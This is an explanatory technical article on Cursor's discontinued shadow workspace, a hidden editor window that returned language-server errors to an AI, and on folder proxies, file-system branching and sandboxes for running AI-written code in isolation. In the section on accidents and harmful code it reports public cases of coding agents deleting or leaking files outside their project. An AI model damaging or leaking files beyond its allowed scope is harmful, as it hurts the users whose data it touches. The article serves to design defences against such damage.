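# Cursor's Shadow Workspace: Letting an AI Check Its Code in a Hidden Editor Window

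## What was the shadow workspace, and why did Cursor want it?

The shadow workspace was an experimental feature of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. It gave an AI model a hidden editor window where it could change a programmer's code and collect the resulting error reports while the programmer kept working in the visible window. Arvid Lunnemark, a co-founder of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, described the design in a September 2024 blog post. Cursor has since removed the feature.

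Suppose a program contains a function `sendInvoice(customerId, amount)`, and both arguments must be numbers. A programmer asks an AI to bill the customer at the end of a checkout, and the AI writes `sendInvoice("Maria Lopez", 40)`, passing a name where the function takes a number. The function is defined in another file, which the model may never have read. Normally the programmer accepts the suggestion, sees a red underline and has to fix the error. The software that produces the underline is already on the programmer's machine. With a shadow workspace, the model could receive the same error report first and correct the call before the programmer saw any code.

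### Cursor and language servers

Cursor is a "fork", or modified copy, of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's popular editor. Lunnemark and three other founding members of the team, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif and Aman Sanger, discussed it in an October 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*. Truell said they didn't write a plug-in for VS Code because a plug-in has limited control over the editor, and the founders expected AI to change programming so much that they were unwilling to accept those limits. Real Python's 2026 reference entry, *Cursor*, describes the product as an AI coding agent that ships as an editor, but in 2024 it was still mostly an editor, with AI that completed code, answered questions and rewrote passages on request.

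The red underlines in such an editor usually come from a language server, a program that analyses code in one programming language and reports errors, types and definitions to the editor. For example, the TypeScript developers maintain one for TypeScript, and the Rust developers maintain one for Rust. All language servers of this kind communicate with the editor through a shared message format, the Language Server Protocol (LSP), so the makers of VS Code do not have to build support for every language into the editor. A programmer can also use a language server to jump from a function call to the function's definition, or to find every use of that function. Lunnemark said that coding in a big project is really hard without these features.

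"Lint" here means any error or warning that a language server or similar tool reports without running the code. The wrong argument in `sendInvoice` would produce one, but lints don't reveal every mistake. If the function takes the amount in cents and the AI passes 40 for a forty-dollar bill, the customer is billed forty cents, and the language server reports nothing because the type is right. To catch that mistake, a person or program has to run the code and check the invoice.

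### Why work in the background?

Lunnemark's case for the shadow workspace began with time. Cursor's best-known feature in 2024 was Tab, an autocomplete that predicted the programmer's next edit. Tab had to respond almost instantly, which Sanger said required small models trained for the task. When Fridman mentioned that merging a suggestion into a file took about a second or two, Lunnemark called the delay a pain that the team was working to fix. A tool that has to respond so quickly has little time to write something, check it and try again.

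Background work doesn't have to be fast, because nobody is waiting for it. Lunnemark proposed using more computation there to help with what the programmer would build in the next ten minutes, not just the next few lines. At the time, Cursor did little in the background beyond choosing which code to include in a prompt and "cache warming", which means processing the likely prompt while the user is still typing so that the answer starts sooner.

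More time only helps if the model can use it to write better code, and Lunnemark named two ways to do that. The model can think for longer before it answers, as OpenAI's then-new o1 model did, or it can make an attempt, get feedback and revise. The shadow workspace was an attempt at the second, and the invoice example suggests why feedback might succeed where longer thought fails. A model that has never seen the definition of `sendInvoice` can only guess at the first argument, however long it reasons, while the language server can look it up.

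Giving the model the whole project to read also had drawbacks. Lunnemark said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that filling a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) made the model slower and sometimes confused it. Cursor therefore had to select what went into each prompt, and any selection could omit a definition the model needed.

The team also could not rely on a model to find its own mistakes by rereading its code. Sanger said that models at the time, including o1, were very bad at finding bugs when simply asked to look for them. Asif raised a related worry: as models improve, they propose larger changes, and programmers have to spend more time checking them. Lints could take over only the mechanical part of that checking, but a computer does that part quickly and far more consistently than a tired reviewer.

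### Why not use the programmer's own window?

Letting the AI type its attempts into the programmer's open files would have made the editor miserable to use, even though the AI could have got its feedback there from the language server Cursor was already running. If the programmer were halfway through a line in the checkout file while the AI tried three versions of the invoice call a few lines above, the text would jump up and down. Red underlines would appear for mistakes the programmer did not make, and the AI's attempts would get mixed up with the programmer's own changes. If the editor saved the file at the wrong moment, a half-finished experiment would become part of the project.

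There is also a problem for the AI, because feedback is useful only if the model can tell which edit caused which error, and the programmer's unfinished line produces its own errors. Lunnemark's answer was to use the hidden window to show the models the same information the programmer gets, without affecting the programmer.

### Goals and requirements

Lunnemark's post set two goals, LSP-usability and runnability, according to *September 2024 Summaries* (2024) from Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs. LSP-usability means that an AI can use language servers to see lints and look up definitions and types for its own edits, as a programmer would. Runnability means that the AI can run its edited code and see the output. Of the two invoice errors, LSP-usability would be enough to catch the customer's name in the wrong place, but catching the forty-cent bill would require runnability.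 The hidden window provided only LSP-usability. In the interview, Lunnemark called running the code "the eventual version".

The post also placed conditions on how Cursor could reach these goals, and Plushcap names three of them:

- **Independence:** the AI's background work must leave the user's coding experience unaffected.
- **Privacy:** the user's code must stay protected while the AI works on it.
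- **Concurrency:** separate pieces of AI work must be able to go on at the same time.

Each is reasonable alone, but they are hard to combine. A language server can check text that exists only in the editor's memory, which is why programmers see underlines before they save. An AI can therefore read the real project from the disk and keep its own changes unsaved. Lunnemark described this rule for the hidden window. The AI could change anything as long as it did not save, since both windows had the same folder open. *Cursor's $29B Secret*, an anonymous retelling of the post, overstates the conflict when it calls LSP-usability and independence inherently contradictory on the grounds that a language server needs the real project, with all its settings and installed libraries, while independence requires keeping the AI away from it.

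Runnability makes independence hard to achieve. Programs normally run from files on the disk, so to test an edit, an AI has to put it where the program will find it. In a shared folder, that means changing the programmer's files. The hidden window alone does not solve this problem, and much of the post deals with ways around it.

The choice of machine created another conflict. Lunnemark wanted the AI to work on the user's own computer so that its environment would exactly match the user's. This also helps privacy, because the checks can run without a copy of the project on someone else's server. But a second editor window leaves less memory for the first. In the Cursor forum thread *Shadow Workspace Opt-in*, one user reported that the feature used about 1.6 GB of additional memory and that answers took much longer to appear. The Chinese AI community site WaytoAGI reposted, with a translation,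 what appears to be Cursor's own documentation, which recommends enabling the feature only on a computer with plenty of RAM.

Many of Cursor's customers did not have such a computer. When explaining to Fridman why Cursor did not run AI models locally, Lunnemark said that more than 80% of its users were on Windows machines, many of which were not very powerful. A hidden window that slows down the visible one is not independent in practice. Concurrency could worsen the slowdown, because each additional window would also need memory. Moving the work to a remote computer would remove that burden, but Cursor would then have to reproduce the user's setup there, which Sanger called an "incredibly tricky problem".

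### The post and the feature's status in 2024

Cursor's blog index dates the post to 1 September 2024 and lists it as "Iterating with shadow workspaces". Fridman called it "Shadow Workspace: Iterating on Code in the Background" when he introduced the subject in October, so Cursor appears to have renamed the post later. The post is about 4,000 words long, according to Plushcap's *Iterating with Shadow Workspaces*. It describes the hidden window, which Cursor had already built, and proposes ways to run code safely, which it had not built. The post ends with open questions about how to build them.

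Lunnemark said in October 2024 that the Cursor team used the shadow workspace internally for experiments. It was off by default for users, who could turn it on in the settings. According to the documentation on WaytoAGI, only some features used it. A later reply in the forum thread *Is cursor shadow workspace still available?* described it as an experimental beta feature.

Users who tried it disagreed about what it did. In *Shadow Workspace Opt-in*, one person compared two workspaces, one with the setting on and one with it off, and reported big improvements. The user who had measured the extra memory also found the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, noticeably better. Another turned the setting on, saw nothing happen and asked how to make it work. None of them gave scores or described repeated trials. If the features they were using never used the hidden window, the reported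 improvements may have come from chance or expectation. The reports are decent evidence that the setting was available and could use a lot of memory, but weak evidence that it improved anyone's code.

### What the founders expected of agents

An agent is an AI that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as an editor or a terminal. In hindsight, the shadow workspace looks like something built for agents, and Lunnemark did speak of "AI agents" modifying code inside it. But in 2024 the founders expected only modest things of agents. Lunnemark thought they were really cool and getting close, but not yet very useful for many things.

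He wanted an agent to fix a bug in Cursor's own chat box, where copying and pasting sometimes failed. He would describe the problem in two sentences and come back a day later to review the repair. The agent would find the right files, reproduce the bug, fix it and verify the fix. The task suits an agent because it is clear what counts as success. But reproducing a bug like that means running the program, and Sanger confirmed in the same interview that Cursor did not yet have a loop in which the AI ran code, read the error and tried again.

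Lunnemark did not expect agents to take over all of programming. He argued that people often do not know what they want until they have seen a first version, so they cannot fully specify it at the start, and exchanging drafts quickly is more useful than leaving an agent to work alone for a long time. Truell objected to programming through a text box, as if messaging an engineering department, because it leaves too many decisions to the machine. He thought good engineering involves many small choices about exactly what to build and what to give up for speed or cost, and he wanted the programmer to stay "in the driver's seat" for a long time.

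Independence mattered so much to the design partly because Lunnemark imagined the programmer still at the keyboard, using a window that the AI must not disturb. The programmer would work on the part of an application that users see while an agent in the background drafted the server code behind it. When the programmer got to the server code, there would be a first version to change.

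## How did a hidden window let the AI check its edits?

The hidden window was an ordinary Cursor window that never appeared on the screen. Cursor and VS Code both run on Electron, a framework for writing desktop programs with web technology, and an Electron program can open a window without showing it. Lunnemark said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this was done by setting a flag, which *Cursor's $29B Secret* gives as `show: false`. The window had the programmer's project folder open and ran the programmer's extensions, the add-ons that start most language servers, so it could collect the errors the programmer would have seen after typing the same edit.

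### One request, step by step

Suppose the AI is adding the `sendInvoice` call to the checkout file.

1. The model proposes an edit, and Cursor puts the text of the file before and after the edit into a request.
2. Cursor opens a hidden window on the project folder, or reuses the one it opened earlier.
3. The hidden window makes the edit in its own copy of the file, in memory, and does not save it.
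4. The language servers attached to that window analyse the new text and send back their lints.
5. Cursor passes the lints to the model, which revises the edit, and the cycle can start again.

*Cursor's $29B Secret* adds that Cursor showed the programmer an edit only after it had passed every check. Lunnemark described nothing so strict.

Most language servers can check unsaved edits because, under the Language Server Protocol, an editor sends the server a file's full text when it opens the file and then sends each change. Until the editor closes the file, the server has to use the editor's version instead of the one on disk. It still reads the other files from disk. The hidden window's TypeScript server would therefore combine the AI's version of the checkout file with the project's real billing code, settings and libraries. The programmer's own server would not have the AI's version, because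 the visible window never sent it.

This arrangement is also why a request includes the text from before the edit. If the programmer has typed something in the checkout file without saving it, the new text exists only in the visible window. Unless the request included it, the hidden window would start from an outdated file. The hidden window would still lack unsaved changes in other files unless Cursor sent those files too.

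Some checkers read only what is saved on the disk, so a hidden window that never writes to the disk cannot use them to check unsaved edits. Rust's build tool, cargo, is one example. The Rust tool bacon-ls works around this by making a second copy of the project inside the build folder. Most of the copy consists of hard links, which are extra names for existing files and take up almost no space. When the programmer changes a file, bacon-ls replaces its link with a real file containing the unsaved text, and cargo checks the copy.

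### A worked example

Lunnemark published the exact form of a request on GitHub, under the username arvid220u, in *Shadow workspace proto file*. The file uses Protocol Buffers, Google's notation for the messages that programs send each other, and defines two calls. `ShadowHealthCheck` has an empty request and an empty reply, so it can only confirm that the hidden window is responding. `GetLintsForChange` submits edits for checking. For each file, its request contains the path, the full text before the edit (`initial_content`) and the full text after it (`final_content`), so the edit is the difference between the two texts.

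Say the checkout file already has one warning, about a variable that nothing uses. The AI adds an import and the faulty call, and `final_content` looks like this:

```ts
import { Cart, markPaid } from "./cart";
import { sendInvoice } from "./billing";   // new

export function checkout(cart: Cart) {
  const coupon = cart.coupon;              // old warning: never used
  markPaid(cart);
  sendInvoice("Maria Lopez", 40);          // new, with a type error
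}
```

The reply would contain a single lint:

- **Message:** Argument of type 'string' is not assignable to parameter of type 'number'.
- **Severity:** error
- **File:** `src/checkout.ts`
- **Position:** line 7, starting at column 15

The reply omits the warning about `coupon` because it was there before the edit, and by default the reply contains only lints that the edit changed. An old project can have hundreds of warnings, and a model that received them all might start fixing code that nobody asked it to touch. Comparing line numbers alone isn't enough to identify the changed lints, because the new import pushes the old warning from line 4 to line 5, which would make it look new.

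Lint positions refer to the final text, so the model can find each error in the version it has just written. A lint that the edit removed has no natural position in that text, so the feedback would include only the errors the edit introduced, not those it fixed.

Sometimes the old warnings matter. If the programmer had asked the AI to tidy up `checkout`, Cursor could have marked lines 4 to 8 in the request, and the reply would have included every lint in that range, old or new. *openJiuwen* (2026) presents a framework for coding agents that ranks the language server's errors, removes duplicates, and limits both the number from any one file and the total. The limits keep the prompt small even when an edit causes hundreds of errors, but they do not separate the agent's mistakes from those already there.

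Cursor could also request quick fixes, the repairs that an editor offers when a programmer clicks on an underlined error. Each quick fix contains replacement text and its position, so Cursor could apply it without calling the model again. For example, if the AI had forgotten the import on line 2, TypeScript would have reported that it could not find `sendInvoice` and offered to add the missing line. According to a comment in arvid220u's file, requesting quick fixes might slow the reply slightly. The interface did not support quick fixes that create or rename files.

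A name in place of a number has no such mechanical repair. The model can learn from the lint that the first argument must be a number, but not which number. It could clear the error by writing `sendInvoice(7, 40)` and send Maria Lopez's bill to a stranger. To get the number right, the model has to look up the function's definition, where the parameter is called `customerId`. Lunnemark said that an AI could go to definitions inside the hidden window, but the published interface doesn't include a call that does this. Cursor may have handled lookups elsewhere, or may still have been planning them.

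The missing call may not have mattered much for a name as distinctive as `sendInvoice`, which a text search would find. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, compared text search with language-server lookups in a small preliminary study of three Claude models. One task was to list every call to a given function in a Python library. About a quarter of the calls that Claude Opus 4.8 listed using text search were false, but none were when it used the language server. It missed a third of the real calls either way, and it used 19% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, with the language server. The language server's advantage was largest for functions with common names such as `stream` and disappeared for distinctive ones.

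Another limit of the interface is that the reply covers only the files in the request. Suppose the AI edits the billing code so that `sendInvoice` requires a third argument. Every existing call to it is now wrong, but the AI will not receive those errors unless Cursor includes the files containing the calls.

### The trouble with new files

The rule against saving caused a problem when the AI created a new file. TypeScript's language server checks each file using the settings in the `tsconfig.json` that covers it. According to the comments in arvid220u's file, the server may choose the wrong `tsconfig.json` if the new file is not on disk. It might then miss an error that the project's stricter settings would catch, or report an error in an import that works.

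The interface had an option to create the new file temporarily, with `.shadowworkspace` and a random identifier in its name to avoid a clash with a real file. The option was off by default, and its name began with `do_not_use_in_prod`, because it had caused problems with Anysphere's own code. Files appearing and disappearing broke "yarn watch", a command that rebuilds a program when its files change. According to the comments, the option should become unnecessary once Cursor had a folder proxy, a folder that looks identical to the project but keeps the AI's changes separate.

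### Why open a whole window?

A second editor is a heavy piece of machinery for checking a few lines, and there were lighter options.

The lightest approach would be to copy the open file in memory, inside the programmer's own window, and let the AI edit the copy. The existing language server could check it, so this would use little extra memory. But the copy needs its own name, and the rest of the project still imports the original. If the AI changed a function in the copy, the server would keep checking other files against the old function. The copy's errors could also appear in the programmer's error list. *LSP didOpen for files outside workspace folder poisons language servers (Metals/Scala)*, a bug report on the Cursor forum, describes a similar problem. Cursor sent a Scala language server many source files from neighbouring folders, and the server compiled them as stray files and flooded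 the user's error list. The shadow workspace was not involved, but copies made for an AI could cause similar errors.

*Cursor's $29B Secret* lists three other approaches that the team rejected. The reasons it gives for their failure are plausible but may be its author's rather than Lunnemark's.

- **Starting separate language servers.** Cursor could run a second TypeScript or Rust server directly, without a window. It would then lose the errors that come from VS Code extensions, such as those for the database tool Prisma. Cursor would also have to work out how to start and configure each server, which the extensions already do.
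- **Duplicating the extension host.** The extension host is the process that runs a window's extensions. A duplicate would include all of them, but it would also need a continuously updated account of which files are open and what they contain. The retelling describes keeping the two in step as a nightmare.
- **Forking the language servers.** Cursor could modify each server to keep two versions of a project, the programmer's and the AI's. This might save a lot of memory, because the two versions are nearly identical. But there is a separate server for almost every language, and Cursor would have to merge its changes into every new release of each one.

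Cursor avoided this work by using a hidden window. VS Code already gives each window its own extension host, and the extensions start their own language servers, so the two versions of the code stay separate. Languages that worked in the visible window would generally work in the hidden one too, including those the Cursor team had never thought about.

The duplication that keeps the windows separate also accounts for the memory use. The 1.6 GB that one forum user reported is probably not the upper limit, since the amount depends on the language and the size of the project. According to *Rust LSP multiplexer*, the documentation for a feature of the programming tool codescout, one additional copy of Rust's main language server takes 2 to 4 GB on a medium-sized project. codescout avoids this by letting several instances share one server. Cursor could not simply do the same, because the shadow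 workspace depended on the AI and the programmer having different versions of the same file, while codescout's instances are all supposed to see the same code.

### Did it help?

Cursor does not appear to have published any measurement of whether the hidden window improved the AI's code. In the forum thread *Benefit of shadow workspace*, one person asked whether the setting affected output quality, and the reply pointed to Lunnemark's post. Another user still wanted to know whether the code would be, say, 5% better. The favourable reports in *Shadow Workspace Opt-in* are weak evidence of an improvement, since Cursor's staff had said when Lunnemark's post came out that only internal features used the shadow workspace.

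Research on similar feedback loops is better evidence, although none of it tested Cursor's design. The clearest improvement is that less code fails to compile. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) compared models with and without access to a compiler. With access, the number of faulty solutions fell from 948 to 334. Syntax errors fell by 75% and references to undefined names by 87%. A hidden window should catch both kinds of mistake. But code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, such as sending an invoice to a stranger.

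*LintEval* (2026) tested this more directly. Models had to clean up files with linter warnings, and tests checked whether the code still behaved correctly. Over three rounds of feedback, all three models removed more of the warnings in the files that passed the tests, but the share of files that passed fell slightly because some of the additional edits broke the code.

A Meta study is the most useful comparison for the shadow workspace. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025) gave an agent built on Meta's Llama models 123 real test failures from the company's code, in 15 programming languages. The agent had to change the code so that the failing tests passed. In one setting, it received no automatic feedback on its edits. In the others, it received reports from static analysis tools (which, like language servers, examine code without running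 it), test results, or both.

| Feedback on edits | Fixed in one attempt | Fixed within five attempts | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 46.3% | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 34.1% | 49.0% | 8.4 |
| Test runs | 43.9% | 61.0% | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3% | 58.5% | 11.8 |

Static analysis raised the number of failures fixed in one attempt from 35 to 42, a gain small enough that another run might give a noticeably different figure. The gain shrank to less than three percentage points when the agent had five attempts, so trying again made up for some of the missing feedback. Running the tests alone raised the number from 35 to 54. Adding static analysis to the tests made little difference to the number of fixes, though fewer of the agent's runs ended in errors.

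The comparison favours running the code, because the agent could run the same tests that were used to judge its success. The tasks also began with failing tests rather than type errors, and the models were weaker than today's. Lints would probably help more when an AI writes new code that calls unfamiliar functions, which was closer to what Lunnemark had in mind.

Feedback can also arrive too late. The hidden window checked an edit only after the model had finished writing it. This hardly matters for a three-line edit, but in a long file the model may build hundreds of lines on an early mistake before it sees any errors. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, avoided this delay by checking Rust code while the model was still writing. Their program completes the unfinished code with placeholders so that the ordinary Rust compiler can read it, then gives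 the model any errors that the placeholders did not cause. They tested seven models on translating C code to Rust and on using recently changed libraries. In most combinations of model and task, early feedback led to fewer compiler errors and more working code than feedback at the end.

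## Why was running the code so much harder than checking it?

The hidden window was safe because the AI never saved anything. But a test program loads code from the disk, so it would run the programmer's old checkout code instead of the version in the hidden window's memory. The AI has to save its edit before it can find the forty-cent bill.

Running the code would change more on the disk than the saved file. The TypeScript compiler writes JavaScript files to an output folder, the test program adds to its logs, and a package manager may replace dozens of libraries. Undoing the AI's edits leaves all of this in place. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Fork, Explore, Commit* that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code keeps snapshots of individual files, but these miss changes from shell commands such as `npm install`. The test might also add a false invoice to a database or email one to Maria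 Lopez.

The AI therefore needs a project folder of its own, where it can save and run anything without changing the programmer's folder.

### Copies, links and clones

Copying the project so that an AI can run its code separately is slow and uses a lot of disk space, because a project on a programmer's machine contains much more than source code. JavaScript projects also keep their libraries in a folder called `node_modules`. In *Sparse worktrees on a 6 GB repo*, the developer vivecuervo7 described a work project with 2.1 GB of these libraries. Installing them in a second folder took about 50 seconds, and a complete second copy, with the server code built, would have taken up more than 15 GB. That is too long to wait each time an AI tries a three-line edit, and copies for several AIs working at once would soon fill the disk.

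Links take up almost no space. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file or folder, so the AI's folder could contain its own source code and a link to the programmer's `node_modules`. But a program that writes through the link changes the original. Hard links have the same problem when a program edits a file in place. bacon-ls replaces each link before writing, but Cursor can't rely on every compiler and test program to do that.

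Symbolic links can also make a test use the wrong files. The Apple developer forum thread *request for a kernel I/O passthrough API for file-backed volumes* describes how Node, which runs most JavaScript outside browsers, follows a link to the file's real location and then searches the folders above that location for libraries. A test that started in the AI's folder could therefore load libraries from the programmer's folder.

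A copy-on-write clone avoids both problems. It looks like a full copy but shares storage with the original, and only the parts that later change in either one take up new space. On a Mac, vivecuervo7 cloned the same 2.1 GB of libraries in about 22 seconds file by file, and in two to four seconds by cloning the whole folder at once. The new working folder, which contained only part of the source code, used about 170 MB of additional disk space. *rift*, a tool for cloning project folders, is advertised as cloning 10 GB in less than a tenth of a second. Apple added cloning to the Mac in 2017, so Cursor could have used it there in 2024.

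Windows was harder because NTFS, its usual file system, can't clone files. *agentdir 0.1.6*, a 2026 tool that gives agents their own workspaces, makes full copies there instead. Microsoft's newer ReFS can clone files, but only when a program uses the right commands. vivecuervo7's first attempt on Windows relied on an ordinary copy command and used 22 GB per folder. After a fix, three folders that appeared to hold 68 GB took up less than 4 GB.

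Even a fast clone goes out of date as soon as the programmer saves a change. If the programmer corrects `billing.ts` while the AI is testing the checkout, the AI keeps testing against the old billing code until Cursor updates the clone. Cloning also works only within one disk volume. In the forum thread, Kevin Elliott, an Apple support engineer, recommended clones over links. The developer replied that the files were spread over several volumes and changed constantly, so there was nothing stable to clone.

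### How a folder proxy works

A folder proxy makes no copy at the start. It is a program that handles every file request in the AI's folder and decides where to find the data. Suppose the real project is in `~/shop` and the proxy's folder appears at `~/shop-ai`. The AI saves its new checkout code and runs a test:

1. The AI writes to `~/shop-ai/src/checkout.ts`. The proxy has no AI version of this file yet, so it copies the real one into memory and changes the copy. The file in `~/shop` stays as it was.
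2. The test program reads `~/shop-ai/src/checkout.ts`. The proxy finds the AI's version in memory and returns it.
3. The checkout code imports `billing.ts`, which the AI has not changed. The proxy reads the real file from `~/shop` and returns that.
4. The compiler writes `dist/checkout.js`. The proxy keeps this in memory too.

The compiler and the test program can use `~/shop-ai` like an ordinary folder. After the test, Cursor can discard everything in memory, or show the AI's edits to the programmer and discard only the build products. The proxy also solves the new-file problem, because a new file can have its proper name and location without appearing in the real project.

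The proxy has to keep track of deleted files. If the AI deletes `coupon.ts` and the proxy only discards its own copy, the next read will find the original in `~/shop` and the file will seem to come back. AgentFS, a file system for agents from the database company Turso, leaves a marker for each deleted file so that later reads report it missing. The proxy also has to merge the two sets of files whenever a program lists a folder.

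Lunnemark's version would have kept the AI's changes in memory, which is fine for source code but risky for build products. The server libraries and build output in vivecuervo7's project came to about 7 GB, more memory than many laptops could spare. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, which is similar to the folder proxy but avoids this problem. It keeps only a table of changed paths in memory and stores the changed files' contents in a separate folder on disk.

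Changes to the same file by both the programmer and the AI are harder to handle. Once the AI has its own copy of `checkout.ts`, it no longer receives the programmer's changes to that file, and somebody has to merge the two versions later. Wang and Zheng's system, BranchFS, prevents these conflicts by making the original folder read-only while any AI branch exists. That suits a programmer who hands over a task and waits, but it would have broken Lunnemark's requirement of independence, because the programmer could not have saved a file until the AI finished.

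### Linux, macOS and Windows

Normally, the kernel, the central part of the operating system, handles a program's file requests by reading the disk. Linux has a mechanism called FUSE, short for "Filesystem in Userspace", that lets an ordinary program handle them instead. When the test program opens a file in `~/shop-ai`, the kernel forwards the request to the proxy, waits for the data and passes it back. According to Plushcap, the post proposes FUSE for Linux. Lunnemark called the idea a "cool thing" that was more difficult on Mac and Windows.

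macOS has no built-in FUSE. A separate package, macFUSE, provided it through a kernel extension, which is code that runs inside the kernel. To allow the extension, a user had to restart the computer in recovery mode and change its security settings. Few people would do that for an experimental setting in a code editor.

In 2025, macOS 26 made this easier. According to macFUSE, supported file systems can now use FSKit, Apple's interface for file systems that run as ordinary programs, without the kernel extension or the restart. But FSKit can be slow for the kind of work an AI would do in a proxy. The developer on Apple's forum counted about 630 read requests for some 440 files in one build step. Each request had to go from the kernel to the developer's program and back, although the files were already on the same computer. A full build has thousands of such steps.

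FSKit also lacks some of FUSE's functions. A developer listed twelve gaps in another forum thread, *FUSE compat surface plans?*, including file locks and extended attributes, which are labels that macOS attaches to files. Elliott answered that Apple had since added interfaces for several of them, including extended attributes, but did not list an interface for locks. The developer needed locks for a network file system that many computers share, but a proxy on one programmer's laptop might not need them.

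Turso's AgentFS avoids both FUSE and FSKit on the Mac by presenting its folder as a network drive, using NFS, a file-sharing protocol that macOS already supports. Turso says this needs no kernel extension or special privileges. NFS is decades old, so a Mac version of the folder proxy was probably possible in 2024.

Windows also had alternatives in 2024, though it lacked built-in FUSE. Third parties had adapted FUSE for it, and since 2018 Microsoft had included the Projected File System (ProjFS), which lets a program fill a folder with files on request. The documentation for Heddle, a version control system for AI agents, describes its ProjFS support as production-ready. But ProjFS is off by default on most versions of Windows, and an administrator has to turn it on. It also works differently from the proxy Lunnemark described. After a program opens a projected file, Windows keeps a real copy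 in the projected folder, and Heddle detects a change only when the program closes the file. The AI's changes would still stay out of the programmer's folder, but they would be on the disk. ProjFS also requires NTFS, while cloning on Windows requires ReFS, so one folder can't use both.

Heddle's Mac version is still unfinished, and its FSKit component needs a permission that Apple grants only to paid developer accounts. A company like Anysphere could easily get that permission. It would take more work to build and maintain a different proxy for each operating system, including Windows, which most of Cursor's users had.

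Even on Linux, FUSE slows down file reads. Wang and Zheng found that BranchFS read a large file at 19% of the normal speed with ordinary FUSE, and at 82% with a newer feature that lets the kernel read unchanged files directly. Creating a branch took less than a third of a millisecond, whether the project had a hundred files or ten thousand. They argue that this is fast enough because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, which takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds to answer.

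That argument holds for small edits but not for large builds. Zhong and colleagues tried building Linux in BranchFS, which added over two minutes to a build that normally takes about 20 seconds. A bug then stopped BranchFS from finishing the test. YoloFS did the same work about as fast as the ordinary file system, then took another 3.5 seconds to copy more than 100,000 changed files into the real folder. YoloFS is fast because it runs inside the Linux kernel, but that means users would have to install a kernel module, much as Mac users once had to for macFUSE.

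### Accidents and harmful code

A folder proxy protects the project from accidents as long as programs use the proxy's folder. If the AI runs a clean-up script there that deletes the source code, the proxy records the deletions and the real files survive. But a script that contains the full path `~/shop/src/checkout.ts` will reach the real file, and so will a malicious program that searches for it.

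Files outside the project need protection too. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the 205 reports that showed where the misuse happened, 42% involved damage or leaks outside the project. The true share could be lower, because people are more likely to report dramatic failures. But a proxy that covered only the project folder would have prevented none of those cases, so YoloFS covers the computer's whole file system.

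No file system can take back data that has left the computer. If the checkout test emails an invoice to Maria Lopez, discarding the AI's files will not recall the message. If a malicious library reads a password and sends it to a stranger, the password is no longer secret, even though no file has changed. BranchFS does not undo network effects either. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing actions in a queue until someone accepts the AI's changes. That could work for an email, but not for a test that needs a reply from a payment service before it can continue.

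The network can also cause ordinary conflicts. Suppose the programmer has the shop running on port 3000, the numbered address where a browser reaches it. The AI starts its own version, which tries to use the same port and fails. If the AI's version uses another port, a test with port 3000 written into it will check the programmer's version and may pass even though the AI's code is broken. Plushcap lists network-level independence among the questions Lunnemark's post left open.

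Containing harmful code requires limits that the code cannot ignore. When OpenAI built a Windows sandbox for its coding agent Codex, it aimed to limit file writes and network access. Its first prototype controlled writes by giving the sandbox a separate Windows identity with permission to change only certain files. InfoQ (2026) reports that the finished design can use firewall rules to control the network. Such limits also hinder legitimate work, since an AI without network access can't download a missing library or test code that calls an outside service. Limiting writes does not protect secrets. AgentFS, for example, lets an agent read everything on the computer, so a malicious program could still leak a password unless something else blocked its connections.

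### The founders' other ideas

Sanger suggested on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Cursor could avoid needing a second folder by using a lock on saving. The AI would hold the lock and work with the real files on the disk, while the programmer edited unsaved copies in memory and still got lints on them. When the programmer tried to run something, they would see a small warning and take back the lock.

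Sanger liked this idea but admitted it might be "hacky". It would need no file-system software, so it could work on Windows and Mac as easily as on Linux. But Cursor would have to put the programmer's versions back on the disk at every handover, and the AI's build products and logs would still be there. If the programmer had left the shop running in a browser, it might reload with the AI's half-finished checkout. The idea also conflicts with the concurrency requirement, because only one AI could hold the lock at a time.

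The founders were concerned about databases as well as files. When Fridman asked how to keep an AI's test from changing a database, Asif pointed to companies that were adding branches to their databases. A branch starts with the same data as the original and stores its own changes separately. Asif said the branch attaches to the write-ahead log, where a database records each change before applying it. A checkout test could then mark a cart as paid in the branch without changing the real cart.

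Sanger wondered about branching a file system in the same way, and Asif said, "Everything needs branching." Fridman objected that so many branches would add up, but Asif replied that clever algorithms could avoid using much space or processing power. BranchFS and YoloFS have since shown that this is possible for files. A complete test may also depend on a message queue, a cache or another company's service, which a branch of the files and database would not cover.

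Sanger would have run tasks of a few minutes on the programmer's own machine while the programmer was still typing, and sent larger changes that took longer to a sandbox on a remote computer. The AI could use port 3000, fill the disk and delete files there without affecting the programmer. Cursor later moved its isolated background work to Git worktrees and remote machines.

But the remote computer has to be similar enough to the programmer's for a test to give the same result. Copying the source code is easy, but the shop may also need a particular version of Node, a local database with test customers, and a file of passwords that the programmer never shares through Git. Some of these requirements may not be written down. Even when vivecuervo7 ran several agents in separate folders on one computer, most of the trouble came from assumptions in the project, such as a fixed port or a shortcut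 in a settings file. On a remote machine, a missing requirement or an assumption that no longer holds could make correct code fail its tests, and the AI might then change that code needlessly.

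## What replaced the shadow workspace as Cursor's agents became autonomous?

Cursor no longer has a shadow workspace. In a 2026 thread on the company's forum, *Is cursor shadow workspace still available?*, staff said they had removed the setting. They wrote that Cursor's agent now checks for lints itself after editing, and that isolated background work has moved to Git worktrees and cloud agents. A user objected that Cursor's agent had just switched the feature on when asked. Staff replied that the agent had probably added the old setting to a file, but that Cursor no longer recognises it, so nothing had started.

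The staff did not say why they removed the feature. Later releases suggest a possible reason: the agent soon got its lints from the programmer's own window, and it next needed somewhere to run code, which a second window could not provide.

Each replacement meets some of the 2024 requirements and gives up others:

| | Agent in the open project | Agent in a worktree | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
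| Gets lints | Yes | Language servers often off | Can run the project's own checks |
| Can run its code | Yes | Yes, after setup | Yes, after setup |
| Leaves the programmer undisturbed | No | Separate files, shared computer | Yes |
| Project stays on the user's computer | Yes | Yes | No |
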